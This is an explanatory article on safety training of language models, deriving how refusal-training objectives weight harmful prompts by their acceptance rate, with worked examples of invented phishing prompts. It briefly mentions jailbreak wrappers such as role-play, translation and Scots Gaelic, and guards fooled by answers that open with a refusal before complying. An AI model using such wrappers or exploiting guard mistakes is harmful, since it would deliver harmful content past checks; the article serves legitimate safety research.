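# Gradient imbalance across harmful prompts in safety training

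## How a model is trained to refuse, and what an acceptance rate is

In safety training, a developer teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. One common method is to collect harmful prompts, sample the model's answers, use a classifier to pick out the safe ones, and train the model to write more answers like those. The model answers some prompts safely much more often than others, so some prompts can contribute far more to the training than others, which is called gradient imbalance.

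A model might refuse a blunt request for a phishing email 9 times in 10, but refuse a similar request wrapped in a long role-play only once in 100. A developer would presumably want the model to learn mostly from the second prompt, since the first needs little fixing. Whether it does depends on the training method and on how often the model's sampled answers are safe.

### The training methods

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

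In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with the answers the model should give, and adjusts the parameters to make those answers more probable. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is zero for an answer the model is certain to give, about 0.7 for one with probability one half, and about 4.6 for one with probability one in 100. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens and have tiny probabilities, so in practice the loss is a sum over tokens. As Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers use the same loss in pretraining. The main difference is that in fine-tuning they leave out the prompt's tokens, so that the model learns to write responses and not to predict users' questions. For safety training, the data are harmful requests paired with refusals.

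The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. To reduce the loss, training changes the parameters by a small step in the opposite direction. Each step uses the average gradient over a batch of examples (256 prompts for the OLMo 2 models that Lambert describes), so each example contributes only part of the update, and prompts that aren't in the data don't contribute to it.

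Rejection-sampling fine-tuning gets its training answers from the model. The developer samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, keeps the good ones, and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those. Lambert reports that successful implementations have sampled 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt and ranked them with a reward model (a second model that scores answers). The rule for keeping answers can affect which prompts stay in the training set. In his worked example there are five prompts with four scored answers each. If the developer keeps the best answer to every prompt, all five prompts stay in. If the developer keeps the five best answers overall, one prompt contributes two answers and another, whose best answer scored only 0.6, contributes none. That prompt drops out of the training set even though nobody chose to remove it.

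Preference training works from pairs. For each prompt the developer has a chosen answer $y_c$, say a refusal, and a rejected answer $y_r$, say a compliant one. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

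where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. In words: compared with its starting point, the model should favour the refusal over the compliant answer. The gradient pushes the log-probability of one up and of the other down, and it pushes hard when the model still has the pair the wrong way round and hardly at all once the gap is wide. There is a catch that matters for refusals. The loss contains only the gap between the two answers, and Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall during training, with the rejected answer falling further. A refusal can therefore win its comparison and still become rarer.

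Reinforcement learning does away with the fixed set of answers. The model writes new answers as training goes on, each answer gets a numerical reward, and the update makes high-reward answers more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}),$$

the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero only when the two are identical. For safety training the reward can come from a safety classifier. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, a paper on safety training with self-written answers, set up a baseline of this sort, with a safety reward between 0 and 1 and a second reward for correct formatting. Their algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which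 samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one against the rest of its group.

### The guard and the acceptance rate

The classifier that sorts the answers is the guard. It reads a prompt together with an answer and labels the pair safe or unsafe; Lee and colleagues use Llama-Guard-3-8B, from Meta. They write $\varphi(x,y) = 1$ when the guard accepts an answer and $\varphi(x,y) = 0$ when it does not. The acceptance rate of a prompt is then the total probability of all the answers that the guard would accept:

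$$\alpha(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\varphi(x,y).$$

The acceptance rate is the chance that the guard accepts a sampled answer. If the guard accepts only refusals, the two prompts above have acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.01. The harmful rate is one minus the acceptance rate, provided that the same judge determines both.

An acceptance rate depends on the prompt, the model and the guard. It changes if the guard is replaced or the same model is trained for another thousand steps. A "hard prompt" is a harmful prompt with a low acceptance rate under the model in training, so hardness also depends on the model and the guard, and a prompt that is hard for one model may be easy for another. The term does not refer to how difficult the question would be for a person to answer.

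The acceptance rate gives the number of safe answers one can expect. What those answers look like is a separate matter, and the accepted distribution describes it:

$$p^{+}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,\varphi(x,y)}{\alpha(x)}.$$

The accepted distribution is the model's own distribution with the unsafe answers removed and the rest scaled up to sum to one. Suppose that in 1,000 answers to the role-play prompt the model writes 7 curt refusals, 3 refusals with reasons, and 990 phishing emails. The acceptance rate is 0.01, and the accepted distribution is 70% curt refusals and 30% reasoned ones. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning teaches the model to give those answers in those proportions.

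### Safe answers that are not refusals

The guard checks whether an answer is safe, and an answer can be safe without being a refusal. If, in the same 1,000 samples, the model refuses 10 times and drifts into harmless advice about email etiquette another 10 times, the refusal rate is still 0.01 but the acceptance rate doubles to 0.02. Half of what the model learns from this prompt is then to change the subject. Some developers may be happy with that, but a developer who wants plain refusals would not be, and could not detect the problem from the acceptance rate alone.

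Researchers define refusal differently, so refusal rates measured under different definitions are not comparable. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal only if it contains a sentence in which the assistant itself says that it cannot, will not or may not do the task. A refusal sentence followed by the requested content therefore counts, while a silent change of subject does not. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) uses nearly the reverse rule. It labels any answer that gives usable help toward the harmful goal as compliance, even if the answer also apologizes, and otherwise counts both explicit refusals and effective safe redirections as refusals. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has a middle category, partial refusal, for answers that decline and then answer anyway.

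Some researchers report refusals separately from safe answers that don't refuse, which seems the clearest solution. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, splits its non-harmful rate this way. For GPT-5, refusals made up most of that rate.

A model can also give an answer that is neither a refusal nor much help to a criminal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic broke GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time, and found that the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. A guard could well accept such answers, and the model would then learn to write more of them.

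Guards also make plain mistakes. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested various classifiers on difficult cases, including answers that open with a refusal and then carry out the request, and found that many earlier classifiers were not robust to them. If a guard labels such an answer safe because of its opening refusal, the measured acceptance rate is too high, and harmful text enters the training set labeled "safe".

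### The test sets

Four test sets recur in this literature.

- HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviours (400 in text, 110 with images), and its main measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of test cases that draw the harmful behaviour from the model.
- StrongREJECT, from Souly and colleagues, has 313 forbidden prompts and an automatic grader that gives zero for a refusal and otherwise scores how specific and convincing the answer is.
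- WildJailbreak, which *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced, is a training set of 262,000 prompts with answers, and it comes with a held-out test set of 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts and 250 harmless prompts that merely look like jailbreaks.
- XSTest, from Röttger and colleagues, measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones (how to kill a Python process, for instance) and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

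### Why developers train on the model's own answers

The developer could avoid problems with acceptance rates by using as a teacher a stronger model that refuses reliably and can write a good refusal for every prompt. The main reason not to is that training on another model's refusals can damage the trained model's other abilities, especially in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

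Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this damage in *Safety Tax*. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to the "alignment tax" that Askell and colleagues studied in 2021. *SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety alignment to after it, or zero if there is no drop.

Huang and colleagues started from s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that gave harmful answers to 60.4% of their test questions. The chat model it was built from gave harmful answers to 16.7%, so the reasoning training had undone much of the earlier safety. They fine-tuned the reasoning model for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of thought from a DeepSeek-R1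 model. They measured reasoning by the average score on three benchmarks of mathematics and science questions.

| s1.1-32B | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model almost perfectly safe on this test but cut its reasoning score by about half, leaving it below the ordinary chat model. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by 7 points and improved safety much less. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some benchmarks, so the two groups' findings conflict.

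The tax could come from refusing or from imitating someone else's refusals, and the experiment offers only weak evidence about which. On another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on the science benchmark by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues conjecture that data close to a model's own distribution does less harm, since SafeChain came from a DeepSeek-R1 model. But harmful answers also fell less there, from 50.7% to 42.1%, so perhaps the training changed that model less overall. Some of the DirectRefusal damage probably comes from training a reasoning model on one canned thought, which would do damage no matter who wrote it.

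Lee and colleagues offer an argument that does not lean on one experiment. Suppose the developer wants the model to answer prompt $x$ only with answers that the guard accepts, and let $r$ be any distribution over such answers. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha(x) + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+}).$$

The left side is the distance between the target and the current model. The first term on the right is the same for every choice of $r$, so changing the source of refusals cannot reduce it. The second term is the extra distance that comes from using answers in proportions other than the model's own, and it is zero only when $r$ is the accepted distribution $p^{+}$. The model's own accepted answers therefore require the smallest change of all the ways to satisfy the guard. The proof is a line of algebra, but whether a smaller change in this sense preserves reasoning is an empirical question.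 Lee and colleagues say that this distance alone does not determine how well the trained model performs.

The unavoidable term is also much larger for the role-play prompt. It is about 4.6 at an acceptance rate of 0.01, compared with about 0.1 at 0.9, so even the closest possible target for the role-play prompt is more than forty times as far from the model's current behaviour as the closest target for the other prompt.

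When a teacher writes the refusals, their number depends on how readily the teacher refuses, and a developer can pick one that nearly always does. When the model's own answers are used, the number depends on each prompt's acceptance rate, and Lee and colleagues warn that direct sampling can yield few accepted refusals to harmful requests. If the developer samples 100 answers to each of the two prompts, the blunt request, on which the model needs little more training, yields about 90 accepted refusals, and the role-play yields about one.

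## Working out how much each prompt contributes to the gradient

The blunt request has ninety accepted refusals and the role-play has one, but the gradient is less lopsided than that count. The model already assigns high probability to refusals of the blunt request, so each of the ninety adds much less to the gradient than the single refusal of the role-play does. Many developers also don't train on all ninety. They keep one answer per prompt or average over a prompt's accepted answers, and either choice changes the shares again.

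### Where the acceptance rate enters

Take a loss in which a rejected answer counts as zero. Lee and colleagues write theirs this way, multiplying the negative log-likelihood of each answer by the guard's verdict $\varphi(x,y)$. If the answers come from the model in training, the expected update for one prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\varphi(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \alpha(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^{+}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

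The guard accepts an answer to prompt $x$ with probability $\alpha(x)$, and a rejected answer adds nothing to the gradient. So the prompt's expected update is its acceptance rate times the mean gradient over its accepted answers. Pooling all accepted answers into one dataset has the same effect, because the number of answers each prompt adds to the pool is proportional to its acceptance rate.

A developer can remove the factor by dividing each prompt's total by its number of accepted answers, so that every prompt counts equally in the loss. This is the normalised loss, and the version above is the unnormalised loss.

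Equal weight in the loss is still not an equal gradient. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what each version maximises. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, summing over the accepted answers gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\alpha(x) = \alpha(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^{+}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the unnormalised update, so unnormalised training performs gradient ascent on the acceptance rate, as ordinary reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward does. Dividing by $\alpha(x)$ gives $\nabla_\theta \log \alpha(x)$, so normalised training performs gradient ascent on the logarithm of the acceptance rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this result as a theorem.

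GRPO falls between the two. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which for a yes-or-no reward in a very large group is $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$. The expected update is then $\nabla\alpha/\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$, which Davis and Recht identify as the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}$. Real groups are small and often contain no safe answer for a hard prompt, so hard prompts contribute even less than this limit suggests.

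What remains is the size of $\nabla\alpha$ itself. A model's probabilities must sum to one, so the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over all its answers, is zero. Whatever the accepted answers contribute to that average, the rejected ones cancel. Write $g^{+}$ for the mean gradient over accepted answers and $g^{-}$ for the mean over rejected ones. Then $\alpha g^{+} + (1-\alpha)g^{-} = 0$, and a little rearranging gives

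$$\nabla_\theta\,\alpha = \alpha(1-\alpha)\,(g^{+}-g^{-}).$$

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) use the sampled form of this equation in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They call the factor multiplying $g^{+}-g^{-}$ the prompt's effective weight. This weight is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for plain expected reward, $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$ for GRPO, and $1-\alpha$ for a method that divides by the success rate, as the normalised loss does.

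GRPO's weighting is described in two ways that can sound contradictory but are both correct. The table in *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) shows a weight that grows without bound on very hard and very easy prompts, whereas Heckel and colleagues describe GRPO as downweighting both. The weight in the table, $1/\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$, multiplies $\nabla\alpha$, which is tiny at the extremes. The product still goes to zero there, but more slowly than it would without GRPO's division.

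### Three prompts and nine shares

To get numbers, suppose that each prompt has a single parameter of its own, a logit $z$, which sets the acceptance rate through

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dz} = \alpha(1-\alpha).$$

This assumes that $g^{+}-g^{-}$ has length one for every prompt and that training on one prompt doesn't affect the others. Neither assumption is true of a real model, but the simplification isolates the effect of the acceptance rate. The gradient on the logit then equals the effective weight.

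We can add a third prompt to the earlier two, a request for the same phishing email posed as a translation exercise. The model answers it safely 3 times in 10. Each cell below gives the prompt's weight, then its share of the total.

| Objective | Weight | Blunt request, α = 0.9 | Translation, α = 0.3 | Role-play, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnormalised loss | α(1−α) | 0.090 (29%) | 0.210 (68%) | 0.0099 (3%) |
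| GRPO, large groups | √(α(1−α)) | 0.300 (35%) | 0.458 (53%) | 0.099 (12%) |
| Normalised loss | 1−α | 0.100 (6%) | 0.700 (39%) | 0.990 (55%) |

The weight formulas come from the papers above, which study mathematics and code. They also apply to refusals because the derivation requires only a yes-or-no verdict on each answer. The nine percentages are calculated from three invented prompts, not measured.

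Under the unnormalised loss, the blunt request contributes ninety accepted answers to the role-play's one, but each of the ninety pulls on its logit with a force of 0.1, against 0.99 for the role-play's answer. The ratio of their pulls is therefore about nine to one. The role-play, on which the model fails almost every time, still gets only 3% of the update.

The objectives' weights differ more for even harder prompts. When the acceptance rate falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the unnormalised weight becomes 100 times smaller, GRPO's weight becomes 10 times smaller, and the normalised weight barely changes.

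The mix of prompts matters as much as the formula. In a dataset of 900 blunt requests and 100 role-plays, the role-plays together contribute 1% of the unnormalised gradient, 4% of GRPO's and 52% of the normalised one. A developer who collects many prompts that the model already refuses can therefore reduce the hard prompts' share of the gradient without changing the loss function.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to a real spread of difficulty, using Llama-3.1-8B's solve rates on 215,608 math problems from the Big-Math dataset. Dr. GRPO is GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so its weight is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. Prompts of extreme difficulty get 13.9% of the gradient under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO, while medium prompts get 22.8% under Dr. GRPO and 17.5% under GRPO. These shares are also computed, from a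 fixed set of solve rates rather than a training run.

The weights also determine how long a hard prompt takes to learn. Suppose the role-play's logit follows its own gradient at a constant small step size. Integrating the weights gives the training time needed for its acceptance rate to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, which is 108 units under the unnormalised loss, 20 under GRPO and 6 under the normalised loss. Heckel and colleagues analyse a different simplified model, in which each update shifts the answer probabilities directly, with a KL penalty on the size of the shift. Their formulas give 4.6, 1.4 and 0.7 units for the same rise. The order is the same, but the ratio of the slowest time to the fastest falls from about 19 to about 7, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact ratios.

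Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, prove an upper bound on the gradient without the one-logit assumption. It holds for any model whose log-probability gradients have bounded length. For a group of $g$ answers, scored by reward minus the group average, the expected squared length of the gradient is at most a constant times $\alpha(1-\alpha)(g-1)/g$, so the gradient must vanish as the acceptance rate $\alpha$ approaches zero or one. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) shows something similar for rewards of any kind. The expected gradient is near zero when the reward barely varies between answers, whatever the average reward, so a prompt the model nearly always fails contributes little to the gradient, as does one it has already mastered.

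### How rules for keeping prompts change the shares

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning usually applies a further rule to the samples before computing the loss. The strictest rule in use comes from SafeChain, the dataset of long safety reasoning described earlier. The developer samples five answers, keeps the prompt only if the guard accepts all five, and then picks one of them at random. Lee and colleagues point out that a prompt is kept with probability $\alpha^5$. They tried the rule as a baseline, and it did little to improve safety.

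The blunt request survives 59% of the time, the translation request about once in 400 attempts, and the role-play once in ten billion. A surviving prompt contributes one accepted answer, so its expected weight in the one-logit model is $\alpha^5(1-\alpha)$. The blunt request accounts for 97% of the gradient and the translation request for nearly all the rest. On harmful prompts, the rule therefore selects the ones that need no training. It may still have a sensible purpose, since five safe answers in a row are good evidence that the guard did not let an unsafe answer through by mistake.

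The lenient rule is to keep the prompt if at least one of $K$ answers is safe, which happens with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$. If the developer then trains on one accepted answer, or on the average over all of them, the expected weight is

$$\left(1-(1-\alpha)^K\right)(1-\alpha).$$

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves the general form of this as its central theorem. Averaging over the successes among $K$ samples, and skipping the prompt when there are none, multiplies $\nabla\alpha$ by $(1-(1-\alpha)^K)/\alpha$. When $K=1$, this factor is 1, which gives the unnormalised objective. As $K$ grows, it approaches $1/\alpha$, which gives the normalised one. So taking more samples per prompt changes the objective the developer is optimising, as well as reducing noise.

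| Rule | Blunt request kept | Translation kept | Role-play kept | Role-play's gradient share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 safe | 59% | 0.24% | 0.00000001% | about 0 |
| At least 1 of 5 | 100% | 83% | 5% | 7% |
| At least 1 of 30 | 100% | 100% | 26% | 24% |
| At least 1 of 100 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 44% |
| At least 1 of 300 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 54% |

The last column is an average over many prompts like the role-play, but any one dataset either includes a given prompt or leaves it out. If a developer samples 30 responses to each of 1,000 prompts with an acceptance rate of 0.01, about 260 of the prompts will get at least one accepted response. The other 740 will be missing from the dataset, no matter how the developer weights the prompts that remain.

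*CHASE* (2026), a safety-training pipeline built around adversarial rewrites of harmful requests, uses the lenient rule with one addition. It keeps any refusals among several sampled responses to a prompt, and if there are none, another model writes one.

Davis and Recht describe a procedure whose objective is exactly the logarithm. It keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of accepted answers. One accepted answer takes an average of $1/\alpha$ samples, which is 1.1 for the blunt request, 3.3 for the translation request and 100 for the role-play. The role-play would then take about 96% of the samples and contribute 55% of the gradient.

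### What a fully safe target costs

The shares measure how training effort is divided among the prompts. Judging whether that division is right also requires a measure of how much the model's responses to each prompt have to change, which the divergence formula from Lee and colleagues provides. The formula's unavoidable term, $-\log \alpha(x)$, is the smallest divergence a fully safe target can have. In natural-log units, it is 0.11 for the blunt request, 1.20 for the translation request and 4.61 for the role-play. It rises by 2.3 with each further tenfold drop in the acceptance rate $\alpha(x)$.

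By this measure, the role-play prompt accounts for 78% of the change that the three prompts require. It gets 3% of the unnormalised gradient, 12% of GRPO's and 55% of the normalised one. The normalised share is closest to 78% because maximising $\log\alpha$ is the same as minimising $-\log\alpha$, so normalised training directly reduces the quantity measured here.

Lee and colleagues also prove that if the divergence from the safe target to the trained model on a prompt is $\delta$, the trained model's acceptance rate on that prompt is at least $e^{-\delta}$. To guarantee 90% safe answers to the role-play, training has to reduce its divergence from 4.61 to 0.11. This guarantee applies to each prompt separately, so a low average loss over a dataset full of easy prompts is little evidence of safe answers to the hard ones.

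$-\log\alpha$ measures only movement in probability, not how bad the harmful answer would be or how often people send the prompt. A developer might reasonably put less effort into a jailbreak that nobody uses than this value would imply.

### Whether the shares predict what a model learns

Davis and Recht are unimpressed by arguments over how to weight prompts, and see no reason to prefer any transformation over the plain acceptance rate. All these objectives increase with the acceptance rate, so a sufficiently flexible model trained to the end would give only safe answers under any of them. They compare the dispute to one over which standard loss to use for a classifier, but acknowledge that the choice may affect the course of training.

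That allowance seems to matter a lot, because developers stop training long before the end. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tests this on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark where one can compute the logarithmic objective exactly. A network trained from scratch on expected reward made no meaningful progress from its low initial success rate, even with a very large number of samples. The same network improved steadily when trained on the exact logarithm, and training on the sampled approximation worked nearly as well given enough samples per image.

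Measured gradients also broadly fit the formulas. The same paper plots the length of each prompt's gradient against its success rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Gradients are longest on prompts with success rates near zero under the approximation to the normalised objective, but not under GRPO. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning on automatically checked problems, finds that easy subsets tend to have larger gradients than hard ones. GRPO's weight is symmetric around a success rate of one half, so this result fits the formula only if the easy problems had success rates closer to one half than the hard ones did.

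In the comparison most relevant to a developer, Heckel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on an arithmetic puzzle, starting from a success rate of about 0.025. Weightings that favour hard prompts reached about 0.80, compared with about 0.74 for GRPO and plain expected reward. Success rates were similar for the first 150 to 200 steps and diverged only when the remaining failures were concentrated in hard prompts. On two mathematics datasets where the model started with a success rate of 0.3 to 0.4, favouring hard prompts made no noticeable difference.

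Safety training could resemble either case. A model that has lost most of its refusals has low acceptance rates on nearly every prompt, while a mostly safe model has them on only a few. The late separation of the curves suggests that the weights might also matter in the second case, but this is an extrapolation from arithmetic.

One result from the same experiments is a reason not to look only at expected gradients. Heckel and colleagues also tried plain rejection sampling, which learns only from successes. In large groups, it has the same $1/\alpha$ weight as their best-performing method, but it did significantly worse than everything else they compared it with, including GRPO. The best-performing method also learned from failures, by lowering their probability.

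Noise probably explains part of this. In the one-logit model, the gradient from a single sampled answer has a mean of $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)^3}$, if rejected answers count as zero. Averaging over $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ samples reduces the noise to the size of the mean. One sample is more than enough for the blunt request, but the role-play needs 99. Giving a prompt a larger weight doesn't help, because it scales up the noise equally. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) concludes that if every prompt carried the same signal and differed only in noise, the best weight would be proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is largest for prompts of medium difficulty. The case for weighting hard prompts more heavily therefore depends on their carrying more signal. The paper finds that their gradients are more informative, but that they give fewer usable batches.

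### Easy prompts can teach hard ones

The one-logit model leaves out how learning on one prompt changes a network's behaviour on others, which is the main reason to train a network. With shared parameters, the role-play's logit moves by its own weight plus the sum of every other prompt's weight times its overlap with the role-play. The overlap is the inner product of the two prompts' logit gradients.

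Suppose the overlap between the role-play and each of the other two prompts is $c$, where a prompt's overlap with itself is 1. Under the unnormalised loss, training on the role-play raises its logit by 0.0099, and training on the other two prompts raises it by $0.30c$. The two contributions are equal at an overlap of 0.033, and at 0.1 the other prompts supply three quarters of the role-play's improvement. So a 3% gradient share does not mean that the model learns only 3% as much about refusing role-plays. Under the normalised loss, most of the improvement comes from the role-play's own data unless the overlap is large.

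The overlap could also be about zero, or negative. A model may comply with the role-play because it doesn't treat it as the same kind of request as the blunt one. More practice at refusing blunt requests might then strengthen only its response to blunt wording. The algebra doesn't determine the overlap, which presumably differs from one jailbreak to the next.

The evidence from mathematics on whether easy problems help is mixed. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned much more slowly from hard problems alone than from the full dataset. But the model trained on hard problems alone did better on problems that the starting model could not solve, when given 128 attempts at each. The easy problems sped up training but seem to have reduced performance on the hardest problems.

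Overlap also matters within a group of prompts. If 100 blunt requests all push the parameters in the same direction, their gradients add up to 100 times one gradient, whereas the total for 100 jailbreaks that push in unrelated directions is only about 10 times as long as one. Adding up individual weights therefore overstates the influence of a varied group of hard prompts, so measuring that influence requires adding the gradients as vectors.

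### Answer length, clipping and the optimiser

Longer answers add more terms to the loss, but on average they don't contribute more to the gradient, as long as the loss sums over tokens and the answers come from the current model. The mean gradient over accepted answers equals $\nabla\log\alpha$ whatever their length. If the first sentence determines the guard's verdict, everything after it is the model's ordinary continuation, whose gradients average to zero, so the extra tokens add only noise.

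Many losses, however, divide each answer's total by its length, as the GRPO loss in Aphale and Liu does, so length does change the shares. Suppose that safe answers to the role-play run to 200 tokens, because the model reasons its way out of the fiction, and safe answers to the other two prompts run to 50. If every answer has the same small number of tokens that decide the verdict, dividing by length cuts the role-play's relative weight to a quarter, and its share of the normalised gradient drops from 55% to about 24%. Heckel and colleagues note that existing algorithms differ in whether they average by answer, by prompt or by token. A developer who wants to know the shares has to check which one the training code uses.

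Gradient clipping limits the length of the whole batch's gradient by shrinking every prompt's contribution by the same factor, so the prompts' shares within that batch do not change. Across batches, it reduces the relative contribution of prompts that produce long gradients, which under the normalised loss are the hard ones. In the extreme case of one prompt per batch and a limit of 0.5, the weights 0.1, 0.7 and 0.99 become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the role-play's share falls from 55% to 45%.

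Some developers clip the coefficients on individual tokens instead, which can do more damage. In GRPO the rare safe answer to the role-play gets a coefficient of $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$, or about 10, while a safe answer to the blunt request gets 0.33. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) documents this pattern in real training runs, where hard prompts produce a long tail of large positive coefficients and easy prompts produce a long tail of large negative ones. It proposes cutting off both tails. If we set the cut-off at 2 for illustration, the role-play's share of the GRPO gradient falls from 12% to 3%, the same as its share under the unnormalised loss. This is the intended effect, because the paper's stated aim is to make extreme prompts behave more like medium ones, but it would be the wrong effect for a developer trying to fix hard prompts.

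The optimiser can also change each prompt's share. Most developers use Adam or a close relative, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. If every prompt had its own logit and the gradients were exact, Adam would cancel the weights and give each of the three prompts a third of the movement under any objective. If all prompts moved the same parameters, Adam would rescale their contributions together and leave the shares unchanged.

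Published results differ on whether Adam evens out unequal contributions to the gradient. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, found that plain gradient descent learns infrequent words much more slowly than frequent ones, and that the gap is smaller with Adam. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* concludes that Adam does not help prompts with nearly constant rewards, because it normalises the gradient of the whole batch, and those prompts still contribute a negligible part of it. Both findings can hold if rare words mostly have their own parameters and hard prompts share theirs with other prompts. Lee and colleagues, for instance, train only small add-on matrices in the attention layers, which every prompt passes through, so Adam probably does little to even out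 the prompts' contributions in that setup.

Noise reduces how much Adam corrects the imbalance, even in the favourable case. If each step uses one sampled answer and rejected answers count as zero, the average gradient divided by its typical size is $\sqrt{\alpha}$. The role-play prompt then accounts for 6% of the movement instead of a third.

### A fixed dataset keeps its initial weights

All the shares so far describe the first step of training. In GRPO, the model writes new answers throughout training, so each prompt's weight changes with its current acceptance rate. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer usually samples once from a frozen copy of the starting model and uses that dataset for the whole run. Lee and colleagues do this to save computation, and they list as a limitation that the data increasingly differ from what the model would currently write.

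For the unnormalised loss, a fixed dataset changes the weight from $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ to

$$\alpha_0\,(1-\alpha_t),$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the acceptance rate when the developer collected the data and $\alpha_t$ is the rate now. The second factor falls as the model learns, but the first never moves. Suppose the role-play's acceptance rate has climbed to 0.5. With fresh samples its weight would now be 0.25, the highest possible, because safe answers have become common enough to learn from. With the fixed dataset it is 0.005, fifty times smaller and half of what it was at the start.

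The role-play's share can still rise, because the easier prompts contribute less as the model learns them. Suppose the acceptance rate has reached 0.99 for the blunt request and 0.9 for the translation request, but has not changed for the role-play. The weights are then 0.009, 0.030 and 0.0099, and the role-play's share has risen from 3% to 20%. However, its own gradient is as weak as before, and by that point in training the learning rate has often decayed too.

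Under the normalised loss the factor $\alpha_0$ is absent, so a fixed dataset doesn't reduce the role-play's contribution in this way, as long as the dataset includes the role-play at all. With refusal steering, where the developer adds an instruction to refuse while generating the answers, $\alpha_0$ becomes the acceptance rate with the instruction in place. If the instruction raised the role-play's acceptance rate from 0.01 to 0.8 and left the mix of safe answers unchanged, its initial weight under the unnormalised loss would rise from 0.0099 to about 0.79. Without the instruction, the other two prompts have a combined initial weight of 0.30.

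## Measuring acceptance rates and the imbalance

The acceptance rates for the three phishing prompts are invented. A developer with a real model has to estimate the rates from samples. The estimates are least reliable for hard prompts, because few answers are accepted and a larger share of those are the guard's mistakes.

### Estimating one prompt's acceptance rate

For each prompt, the developer samples $K$ answers, runs the guard on each, and divides the number accepted by $K$. The sampling settings should match those that will produce the training data, especially the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. To study how refusals vary between samples, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 answers per model to each of 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Pooling those 20 answers would not give the acceptance rate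 at any one temperature. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable token, so repeated sampling returns nearly the same answer and the estimate is near 0 or 1.

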